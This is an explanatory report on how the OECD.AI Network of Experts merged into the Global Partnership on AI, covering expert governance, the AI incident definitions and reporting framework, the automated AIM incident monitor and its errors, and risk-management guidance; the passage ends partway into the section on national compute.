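# The OECD.AI Network of Experts and its merger with the Global Partnership on AI, 2023–2025

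## How the network worked and what the 2024 merger changed

The OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI) is an informal body of unpaid specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and works mainly through research, statistics and non-binding standards. These standards include the 2019 OECD AI Principles, which set out what its members mean by trustworthy AI. ONE AI's small expert groups help governments put the Principles into practice.

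In July 2024 the OECD merged this work with that of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France announced in 2019 and which began in 2020 with 15 founding members. The combined body took GPAI's name. The OECD (2024) counted 44 member countries in its announcement and promised to pool the experts of both sides. The effect on the experts is less obvious than the announcement suggests, because the two organisations had given them quite different powers.

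### The rules for experts at the OECD

ONE AI grew out of a temporary group of experts. In 2018 the OECD committee now named the Digital Policy Committee, made up of government delegates, convened the group to do preparatory work for the AI Principles. According to the network's terms of reference, the committee judged the approach a success and agreed in July 2019 to create a standing network, which first met in early 2020. In early 2022 the committee turned the network's group on national AI policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). Its members are primarily national officials who handle AI policy. The remaining expert groups then contributed their work to the OECD through AIGO.

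A draft becomes an OECD paper when the governments on AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee agree to it. The expert groups have no official standing and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name.

The OECD (2024) issued the current terms of reference on 17 July 2024. Under them, experts can be nominated by government delegates and by four stakeholder bodies, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The Secretariat, the OECD staff who run the groups, passes each nomination to the relevant group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the person. An OECD country may nominate up to two members per group, and the co-chairs and Secretariat may allow partner countries to do the same. Some participants are observers, a status that matters in practice only when a meeting room has too few seats. The Secretariat and co-chairs can also invite people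 directly, for rare expertise or to correct an imbalance of region, gender or sector.

Expert status lasts one year and is renewable. The Secretariat records attendance, and at the end of the year the co-chairs weigh it along with the expert's interest and the skills the group will need next. An expert who changes jobs must tell both the Secretariat and the nominating body, which may then send a replacement.

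Each group meets by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Under the terms, the minimum commitment is roughly two and a half hours a month, or three to five for a co-chair. The OECD pays no fees and covers travel costs only in exceptional cases. That probably favours people whose employers already pay them to follow AI policy over others, such as a researcher at a small charity.

The Secretariat selects each group's co-chairs after consulting member countries and some experts. The co-chairs seek full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a text, but they may settle for "rough consensus". The terms describe this as agreement by a broad majority and set the minimum at 50% plus one. If a group falls short of that, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

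The Secretariat also writes the reports. It must accurately reflect the group's "deliberations and choices", but experts have no right under the terms to sign off the final text or attach a dissent. Participants must keep discussions and drafts confidential, and public summaries name speakers only if they agree, so an outsider can rarely tell which expert changed what.

### Why GPAI needed a new home

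GPAI's experts had more formal power. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), they served as individuals for three-year terms and could nominate themselves. They elected the co-chairs of their working groups and held six of the twelve voting seats on the Steering Committee, which shaped the annual work plan. The committee needed a two-thirds majority, so either the six experts or the six government representatives could block a proposal by voting together. The experts in each working group had "sole responsibility" for its reports, but they had to show drafts to governments for comment.

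Governments made the final decisions on most other matters through their Executive Council, which appointed the experts and approved the projects and the budget. The terms also limited GPAI to the application of AI and left high-level norms and policy to others.

That last restriction frustrated experts and led to few useful outputs, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The experts had joined believing they would help make international policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should supply practical tools for policies that governments made elsewhere. The paper identifies two other weaknesses. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised the substantive work, so other member countries felt little ownership. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal or voluntary, so its finances were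 shaky and staff left often.

The immediate cause of the merger was that GPAI needed a new hosting agreement for its secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. According to the concept note *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to conclude one. The note does not explain why. Members then obtained a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group of initially 18 countries to find a lasting arrangement.

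On 7 March 2024 this working group put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI brand. The Executive Council chose the second option that day. It approved the detailed plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as consent.

The plan was also cheaper for GPAI members, which had each been contributing EUR 54,000 a year to the secretariat. Under the merger, the OECD's core budget would cover most of the cost, and only members that did not already pay into that budget would owe a fee, initially EUR 20,000. At the launch, these were mainly the six members outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

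Ministers announced the result in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. The Indian government's record, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), includes a commitment to merge ONE AI and GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group into "a single expert community".

### The new structure

The partnership's main working body is the Plenary, in which all member governments sit. Under the concept note, it meets at least twice a year to set the work programme and budget, admit new members, and approve papers and declassify them, the formal step that allows an OECD document to be published. It decides by consensus. Business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and the co-chairs of the expert groups attend as observers, who may speak but take no part in decisions.

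Between Plenaries, perhaps once a month, a smaller Steering Group prepares the agenda and project proposals. Its members are interested governments, the stakeholder bodies and the expert co-chairs. All of them may propose items, but the group cannot make decisions. The Council, a meeting of ministers, is above both the Steering Group and the Plenary. It gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done.

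Beneath these bodies is the expert community, which the plan would build out of ten existing groups. ONE AI brought six:

- AI, data and privacy
- the AI index
- AI risk and accountability
- AI futures
- AI incidents
- AI compute and climate

GPAI brought four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Some overlap is clear from the titles. Under the plan, the Secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication in consultation with the Steering Group.

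Three Expert Support Centres transferred from GPAI: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. Their own governments fund them. Each has a seat on the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary, and can propose or run practical projects.

The plan also lets experts and Centres bypass the Plenary by pursuing projects outside the official programme. These projects carry a separate "affiliated" brand with its own logo and receive no money from the partnership's budget. Experts and Centres must notify member governments through the Secretariat, and the governments then have three weeks to comment. The concept note does not specify whether a government's objection is enough to stop a project.

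### Two papers, before and after

Two documents from the same expert group, one from before the merger and one from after, show most clearly how a group's work became a published paper.

The earlier paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), traces its origins to workshops held between July and October 2022 by a former expert group on classifying AI systems. The Secretariat took a concept note to AIGO that November, and the OECD formally set up the incidents group in January 2023. The group discussed the text at six meetings up to February 2024, and AIGO discussed it at five. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, both OECD officials, led the drafting. They credit Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes, an outside expert, with initial research and drafting. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper by written procedure on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published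 it on 6 May.

Experts could change this text by persuading its drafters. AIGO's delegates could do the same with more leverage, because their governments also sat on the committee that had to approve it. Only governments could block it. OECD committees normally work by consensus, so one member's objection can hold up a paper that every expert supports.

The later document, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), proposes a common format for reporting incidents. It lists four expert group meetings between February and October 2024 and one AIGO discussion, in June. After the merger, governments next discussed the paper at GPAI's first Plenary, in November, and GPAI approved it by written procedure on 13 December 2024. The final version is dated 3 March 2025.

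The same four co-chairs oversaw both papers, and Perset and Aranda again led the drafting, now with their colleague Bénédicte Rispal. But final approval now lay with all members of the partnership, so India or Senegal could withhold consent on the same terms as France. The later paper's acknowledgements list two contributors from the Indian government and one from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which suggests wider participation.

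The reporting framework is only a partial test of the new system, because it was half finished when the system took effect. A paper started under the merger plan goes through more stages. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and returns to the Plenary for further comment or approval. Experts can therefore influence a paper early, and their co-chairs can argue for their views later, but they still cannot force a text through or block it.

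The summary record of the ministers' meeting in Belgrade on 4 December 2024 (GPAI, 2025) shows how consensus works in practice. The New Delhi text had reaffirmed support for UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone suggested mentioning the Recommendation in the Belgrade declaration, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned", and the reference stayed out. One delegation also needed more time for its internal approvals, and the declaration would not count as adopted until every delegation had finished.

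### Whether the experts gained

In the New Delhi text, members committed to "retaining and strengthening" GPAI's multistakeholder nature. Whether they did so depends on which experts one considers.

| | ONE AI, July 2024 terms | GPAI before the merger | Merger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Nomination by governments or stakeholder bodies, or invitation | Nomination by members, or self-nomination | Nomination by members, or invitation by the Secretariat |
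| Term | One year, renewable | Three years, renewable | No time limit |
| Choice of co-chairs | Secretariat, after consultation | Election by the group | Not specified |
| Drafting of papers | Secretariat | Experts | Secretariat, in consultation with experts |
| Final approval | Digital Policy Committee | The experts leading the project | Plenary |
| Votes on a steering body | None | 6 of 12 | None |

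The merger modestly improved the standing of ONE AI's experts. Their co-chairs could already attend AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee to present work when the occasion arose. Now they had a standing place in the Plenary and the Steering Group, and could propose projects. But the value of a non-voting seat on a body that takes no decisions depends on how governments choose to use it.

GPAI's experts gave up more, because the plan includes neither self-nomination nor any equivalent of their six votes. They keep control of their own reports only when they work under the affiliated brand, outside the budget.

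This exchange was arguably good for the experts. Their old votes gave them influence in an organisation whose reports had no clear route into policy, whereas the new arrangement, Brookings argues, gives them a direct channel to the officials who write OECD recommendations. Experts who joined GPAI to affect policy may well be better off, but those who joined to publish independent findings are probably worse off, because governments must now agree before those findings can appear as official GPAI work.

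The documentation never fully reflected the plan. The terms of reference of 17 July 2024 came out two weeks after the New Delhi meeting, yet they describe ONE AI alone and mention GPAI only as one of several bodies whose meetings might be a convenient occasion for experts to gather in person. They also set one-year terms, whereas the concept note provided for no time limits. The two are consistent if "no time limits" means no cap on the number of renewals, but neither document includes that explanation. In March 2026 the OECD's website still offered the ONE AI terms, and in July 2026 its page on AIGO still presented ONE AI as the working party's advisory network.

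### The expert community since 2025

The groups were due to resume work in September 2024. In October the OECD wrote on its website that ONE AI and GPAI's experts "are forming a new expert community". In December GPAI adopted the Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024), which confirmed the partnership's name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The declaration also referred to a continuing effort to reach consensus on the new model, so governments had still not settled how it would work five months after the announcement.

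There is little public record of what happened to the ten groups in 2025. A draft version of the OECD's community page from that year has a menu listing all ten themes, plus generative AI and health. "Data governance" and "AI, data and privacy" appear as separate entries, though they are the obvious candidates for a merger. This suggests that the OECD had put the two sets of groups together without merging them, but a website menu, especially a draft, is weak evidence.

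Some of GPAI's old project work has moved to the Centres. OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes nine "GPAI Associated Projects" for 2026, using the final name for affiliated projects. One is a network of research laboratories studying AI in the workplace. Another is for students and began in 2021 in GPAI's future-of-work group. The Tokyo Centre organised a workshop in May 2025 that drew over 170 participants from the expert community.

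The number of experts is also unclear. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, which describes the partnership in 2026, puts the community at over 500 people from government, industry, academia and civil society. The Centres' figure is "240+". The smaller number is unlikely to be just GPAI's former roster, because the 2022 rules capped appointed experts at six per member, or 174 for the 29 members GPAI had by 2024. It may include people who worked on projects without an appointment, or cover only those in touch with the Centres.

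Neither figure is broken down by sector or region. The best available evidence is an older list covering one group. In the 2024 definitions paper, Perset and Aranda thank 43 people associated with the incidents group, from companies, universities, standards bodies, campaign groups and governments. Most worked in Europe or North America. Two were at Brazilian institutions, one was in Australia, and none were at African, Indian or East Asian institutions. The merger should have widened that range, since India, Senegal and Singapore can now nominate on equal terms, but the OECD has not released figures to confirm this.

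It is also unclear whether the group co-chairs gained the Steering Group seats they were supposed to get. The OECD's 2026 summary of the Steering Group lists governments, business, civil society and the Centres, but not the co-chairs. The summary may simply be abbreviated, since it refers readers to the 2024 concept note for the full rules.

The partnership grew to 46 countries plus the European Union when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Its ministers have met less regularly than planned. They had intended to meet in Bratislava at the end of 2025, but the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list current in June 2026, has no entry after Belgrade. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs. According to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), ministers "underlined the success of the integrated partnership" and praised it for connecting research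 and policy. The projects they singled out were largely the kind the OECD already did well, such as policy databases, a catalogue of tools and a toolkit for governments.

Ministers were assessing their own decision, and the summary's only measures of success are new members and a list of activities. Brookings, an outside observer, expected the combination to be "much stronger than the two individual parts", but it published that forecast in September 2024, two months before the first Plenary. Its prediction about funding looks the safest of the three because the OECD's core budget now pays for the Secretariat. Its hope that experts would finally understand their role is harder to reconcile with two sets of rules and two headcounts.

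The experts still meet. The OECD has scheduled a GPAI expert workshop in Paris for 8 December 2026 on AI assurance, which covers ways to test and certify AI systems. The scheduled speakers are from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the standards body ISO and Korea's AI safety institute. The invitation is addressed to GPAI delegates and the "OECD-GPAI Expert Community".

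## Defining, reporting and counting AI incidents

Both papers compared above came from the expert group on AI incidents, which had to agree on what an AI incident is and how people should report one, and also had to track real cases. Cases are tracked through the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public database that software compiles from news reports.

Two of the group's four co-chairs worked for the US government: Elham Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Mark Latonero first at the White House and later at the US AI Safety Institute. Irina Orssich came from the European Commission, and Marko Grobelnik from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research centre in Slovenia.

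In the 2025 reporting paper, Perset and colleagues thank 44 contributors, including government delegates. Some worked for companies such as IBM, Microsoft and the sports retailer Decathlon. Others came from standards bodies, the Dutch data protection authority and non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute. Sean McGregor represented the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, an independent tracker. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although such developers can see failures that never reach the press.

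### What counts as an incident

Before writing its own definitions, the OECD studied those used in other fields. Its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) covers more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws on risk and harm, most of which base their definitions on actual harm, potential harm, or both.

Perset and Aranda made that distinction the main dividing line in the definitions paper of May 2024. In an AI incident, the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

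- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper then grades both by severity.

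| Term | Actual harm? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Yes | Any of the four harms |
| Serious AI incident | Yes | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm of the other two kinds |
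| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society, perhaps beyond its ability to cope |

These categories are broad. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and hate speech and disinformation count as breaches of fundamental rights. An incident can occur before a product is released, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Deliberate misuse also counts, so a system that works as designed can still be involved in an incident.

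The paper classes near misses as hazards, so a self-driving car running a red light is a hazard if it hits nobody and an incident if it injures a pedestrian. That distinction is clear, but the outer limit of a hazard is much less so, because the paper does not say how probable a harm must be to count as "plausible". It also counts AI-related risks as hazards whenever they could lead to incidents, and most uses of AI carry some such risk.

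The definition of a serious incident follows the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, one day before the OECD committee approved the definitions paper. Perset and Aranda also based their definition of an ordinary incident on the EU wording. It is roughly the EU's definition of a serious incident with a lower severity threshold.

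The EU and OECD definitions of a serious incident are close but not identical. Under the EU definition, any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident, whereas the OECD definition requires the breach to be serious. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant could therefore be a serious incident in the EU and an ordinary one under the OECD definition. The OECD definition is wider in other respects because it also covers harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

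Both texts require disruption to infrastructure to be serious *and* irreversible. Read literally, that excludes a long power cut that engineers eventually repair, unless it also kills someone or does other serious damage. The OECD leaves such judgements to each country, which probably made agreement easier but means that countries' totals for serious incidents may not be comparable.

### The reporting form

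The 2025 framework turns these definitions into a form with 29 questions, called criteria. It is meant for both voluntary and mandatory schemes, and countries can add their own requirements.

The drafters began with two trackers (AIM and the AI Incident Database), an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and the OECD's portal on product recalls, which collects government notices about faulty goods from 47 jurisdictions. These four sources list 168 criteria between them, but the drafters worked from a pool of 88, presumably because many overlapped.

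Ten of the 88 criteria went into the form because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. The drafters added the other 19 criteria in the form, called "complementary", to supply important information that the first ten missed. About two-thirds of the form's criteria therefore depend on the judgement of the drafters and the people they consulted.

| Dimension | Candidates | In the form |
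|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The cuts fell most heavily on technical detail. Ten questions about data were reduced to a single checkbox for whether the incident is linked to the training data, with space for a short explanation. This is reasonable for a form that a member of the public might fill in, since outsiders seldom know what data a company used, but it is a weakness for an investigator who wants to know why a system failed. The paper accepts that authorities may need to ask more of people with privileged access.

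Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional. A valid report could omit the facts an analyst would most need to recognise that two accounts describe the same event, or that a product keeps failing.

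The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article promoting the framework, opens with a romance scam in which a woman believed she was talking to Brad Pitt. Nolan (2025), in *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship to convince French*, put her loss at $855,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 901* puts it at $850,000 and attributes the fraud to three alleged Nigerian scammers. The mandatory fields for this case might look like this:

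| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Scammers impersonate Brad Pitt to defraud a French woman |
| Description | Deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced the victim that she knew the actor. Requests for money grew until she had paid €830,000 |
| Link to the AI system | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Submitter | Role, email and affiliation, plus a relation to the case, such as "I am an affected stakeholder" if the victim reports it |
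| Supporting material | Nolan's article and the AI Incident Database entry |
| Severity | Incident, or arguably serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic/property and psychological |

Severity is the hardest field to fill in. The loss was devastating for one person, but the definitions don't specify the amount of money at which harm to property becomes serious, so two careful people could rate its severity differently.

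In AIM, the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France* (2025) groups the case with fake appeals for victims of the Los Angeles fires and a national total of 130,000 online scams. The entry adds reputational harm and harm to rights. It also says the AI's use "directly led" to harm, whereas the reporting framework classes malicious use as an indirect link. The two databases' totals are hard to compare because AIM treats the fraud as an example of a trend, while the other database records it as a separate case.

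### From news articles to entries in AIM

AIM went public in 2023, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported its development. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that groups articles about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025:

1. AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
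2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest and sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
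4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as country, severity and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, favouring those that rank highly in their own countries.
5. AIM compares the new summary with existing ones and finds the ten closest. The model then decides whether any of them describe the same event. If none do, AIM creates a new entry.

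This process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. The delay gives the press time to cover a story. Articles that appear after the fourth day are likely to become a separate event, so a story that returns to the news weeks later, perhaps because of a trial, could be counted twice.

The OECD's description of AIM mentions no human review at any step. People review entries in the AI Incident Database before publication, which helps explain why it is much smaller. The database held 721 incidents in August 2024. AIM held about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 18,580 in late October, an increase of about 25 a day.

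### What the counts show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and groups the themes by whether their share of coverage was increasing, intermittent or declining. Reports on a theme can increase even as its share declines. For example, if total reports doubled while a theme's share fell by a quarter, reports on that theme would still rise by half.

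The number of reported incidents has been rising, but some of the increase may reflect changes in measurement. AIM used older machine-learning methods to classify the news until November 2024, then switched to a new method. In September 2025 the OECD was still relabelling earlier entries with the new method.

The OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview of the group's work, refers to "an exponential increase in AI incidents", while the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because the volume of AI news has also grown enormously. Neither shows whether AI is becoming safer, which would require comparing harm with how much people use AI. A surge in articles about AI company stocks, for example, would lower the percentage without reducing harm.

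The OECD says that it expects media reports to cover only a subset of AI incidents and that it does not verify the articles. A company's private failure will not appear unless somebody tells a journalist. Coverage also varies between countries, so a low count may mean that a country has few incidents or that its press rarely reports them.

Classification errors are a separate problem, and AIM's front page has several examples. On 5 December 2026 the OECD listed a case in which a scammer used AI-generated photographs to target an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. Bank staff and police intervened before he lost any money. This near miss is a hazard under the group's definitions, but AIM labelled it an incident, with a machine-written explanation that the harm "was narrowly averted".

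Of the eight entries dated that day on the page, five were hazards. They included a speech about catastrophic risks from AI by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn. These are harder to call mistakes, since the definition of a hazard includes risks that could lead to incidents. But a reader who sees the number of hazards rising will probably assume that the entries describe dangerous machines rather than speeches about them. Eight entries are too few to estimate how often the database counts speeches and warnings as hazards.

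Grouping can split one story across several entries or combine separate events in one. In October 2026, security researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, and the OECD listed the story three times, once as a hazard and twice as an incident. According to one entry, nobody had reported a breach, while another described widespread cyberattacks. In early December, one OECD entry combined a simulated attack in Britain with a real breach of Canadian government networks, and a second entry covered the Canadian breach alone.

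These examples suggest that AIM is more useful for finding cases than for counting them. A policymaker looking for examples of voice-cloning fraud can open the entries and read the articles, so a duplicate matters little. But anyone who uses the total to measure harm also counts every duplicate and mislabelled speech.

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested how well AIM and the AI Incident Database represent workers. On 1 August 2024, Ledford searched AIM for US entries since January 2023 that listed workers as affected. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. AIM marked 35% of the incidents as future threats, compared with 25% across AIM as a whole.

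The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and read the results by hand. Only 57 incidents met the study's strict test, which required AI to have already contributed to harm or risk for workers in the workplace. This count measures something different from the 600, which came from automatic labels and included predictions.

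Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. AIM had a single relevant label, "workers", which it applied both to people whose jobs AI might replace and to people who build AI. Reliance on the news also appeared to inflate the counts for some sectors. Entertainment featured heavily, partly because reporters covered the Hollywood strikes closely. In the arts, 70% of the worker-related entries were about future threats.

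The study predates AIM's move to language models, so its percentages may no longer hold, but the problem with the "workers" label seems to remain. In December 2026 AIM listed "workers" among those affected by fake photographs of two South Korean actors on a date. Actors are workers, but the entry would be little help to an official studying automation.

### Open submissions and use by regulators

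The group planned to let people, including victims, employees and researchers, report incidents that journalists had missed. The OECD could then use these reports to see whether the 29 questions worked in practice. The group also hoped to add court rulings and decisions by regulators.

The OECD had probably not opened submissions by December 2026. It was still developing the process in September 2025, and over a year later AIM's front page described AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor" in beta and did not mention reports from the public. For now, the framework's main user is the OECD, which uses language models to fill in many of the framework's fields from news articles.

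Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the framework, but neither their paper nor the OECD's promotional article names one that had done so. The European Commission has shown the most concrete interest, writing in its September 2025 draft guidance on reporting under the AI Act that the EU system "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible" (European Commission, 2025).

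The EU can align with the OECD's approach without adopting it. The AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, and the European Commission published its own reporting template with the draft. The EU requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report, whereas the OECD designed its form for anyone to use. Hazards such as the foiled scam in Taiwan would not meet the EU definition, which requires actual harm. The draft does not cover the separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

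## Managing AI risk and measuring compute and its environmental cost

The expert group on AI risk and accountability looked at the stage before an incident, when a company can still prevent harm. Standards bodies, regulators and international organisations had each written their own rules, so the group had plenty to work with. The group on AI compute and climate had far less material. Governments wanted to know how much computing power they had for AI and how much it harmed the environment, but hardly anyone had measured either.

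### Four steps for managing risk

The risk group had three co-chairs, all from European organisations. Nozha Boujemaa was responsible for digital ethics at IKEA, Sebastian Hallensleben headed AI work at VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, and Andrea Renda led research on regulation at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank.

Their starting point was the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), a report from a programme that Germany's labour ministry supports. It reduces risk management to four steps, which the OECD derived mainly from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the general risk standard ISO 31000, and its own guidance on responsible business conduct.

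Suppose a retailer wants to buy an AI system that assigns shifts in its warehouses and warns managers about slow workers. The four steps might look like this:

| Step | What it involves | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Set the scope and criteria, and identify the people and principles involved | List the sites, the workers affected and the relevant OECD principles, such as fairness |
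| Assess | Find the risks to individuals, groups and society, and estimate how likely and how harmful they are | Test whether the system flags disabled or older workers more often |
| Treat | Stop, prevent or reduce the harm, in proportion to the risk | Make a manager review each warning, or switch the warnings off |
| Govern | Monitor, document and consult throughout, and build a culture of managing risk | Put someone in charge, tell workers how the system works and test it again after updates |

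The steps form a loop, so if workers complain that the system penalises toilet breaks, the retailer has a new risk to assess. The report also warns that small risks can add up. One unfair warning may matter little, but hundreds could push a whole group of workers out of their jobs.

According to the OECD, the group's next task was to map other frameworks onto these four steps, including work by NIST, the standards bodies ISO and IEEE, the EU and its standards organisations, the Council of Europe and UNESCO. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* presented the first results in November 2023. It found that all the frameworks analysed followed a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process, although some elements differed.

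This means a company that operates in several countries should be able to reuse some of the work it does under one framework when it follows another. But the similarity is unsurprising at this level of generality, because most sensible ways of managing risk involve finding a problem, judging how serious it is and doing something about it. Two frameworks can share those steps and still require different tests, documents and levels of proof. The group planned for this with a second comparison "one level down" that would look for gaps and differences in terminology.

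### Due diligence guidance for companies

In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) identified two subjects that other frameworks cover less thoroughly: engagement with the people a system affects, and remediation of harm done to them.

The guidance has six steps. A company should:

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management
2. identify and assess actual and potential harm
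3. stop, prevent and reduce that harm
4. track the results
5. communicate what it has done
6. provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate

The first five correspond closely to the earlier framework, but remediation has no obvious equivalent there. A retailer could follow all four steps of that framework and find and fix bias in its warehouse system, yet do nothing for a worker who had already lost her job. Under the guidance, the retailer should also consider what it owes her.

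The guidance applies to three groups of companies. The first supplies the inputs for AI, including data, cloud computing and money. The second designs, builds and runs AI systems, and the third uses them. In the warehouse case, the first group would include the developer's investors, the second the developer, and the third the retailer. Most of the practical examples concern developers and operators. Companies that only use AI may prioritize other problems, such as unsafe factories, if their AI systems pose no significant risks.

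The foreword says that the guidance is based on the work of the expert group, and that the group has over 100 representatives of governments, companies, workers and civil society. It does not name individual drafters, so readers cannot separate the experts' contribution from the Secretariat's. Business, trade union and civil society bodies also reviewed the text.

Two OECD working parties, AIGO and its counterpart for responsible business conduct, oversaw the project. The Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved the text on 26 January 2026. The foreword does not mention GPAI's Plenary, although the merger plan had made the Plenary responsible for approving the expert community's papers. This is probably because the guidance helps companies apply two OECD standards, the AI Principles and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (government-backed recommendations on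 business conduct). Even so, a major product of the risk group followed the pre-merger publication process 18 months after the merger.

The OECD published its due diligence guidance for AI on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). OECD Watch, a civil society network that had lobbied for stronger wording for two years, objected that the text failed to identify "the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", but still considered the guidance useful.

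The OECD avoided a fixed list of risks so that the text would not go out of date, though it included examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks. This was a reasonable choice, but it leaves each company to decide which risks to address first, and some will choose the ones that are cheap to fix.

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law. Governments that support the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run National Contact Points, which promote the guidelines and handle complaints about companies. These offices can use the AI guidance when they consider an alleged breach. Australia's office (AusNCP) was already promoting it in 2026. According to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 for comparing national frameworks with the guidance.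 Such a tool was the last item on the expert group's original work plan.

A separate OECD project deals with disclosure. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. On 7 February 2025, Inside Global Tech reported, the OECD launched a voluntary framework through which companies can describe what they do to make their AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Unlike the due diligence guidance, which sets out what a company should do, the Hiroshima framework lets outsiders see what a company reports doing. Its weakness is that companies with poor practices can decline to take part.

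### A blueprint for national compute

The compute group began meeting in April 2021, usually every three or four weeks. AI compute is the hardware and software needed to train and run AI systems, and governments had largely ignored it in their AI strategies. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win* argued that no government leader could say how much AI compute their country had, how that compared with other countries, or whether it was enough for the country's plans.

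The group tried to help governments answer these questions. Its main product was the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). At the time, the co-chairs were Keith Strier of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath, a British official who had succeeded her colleague Jennifer Tyldesley. Two earlier co-chairs were Sana Khareghani, formerly head of the UK's Office for AI, and Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing centre.

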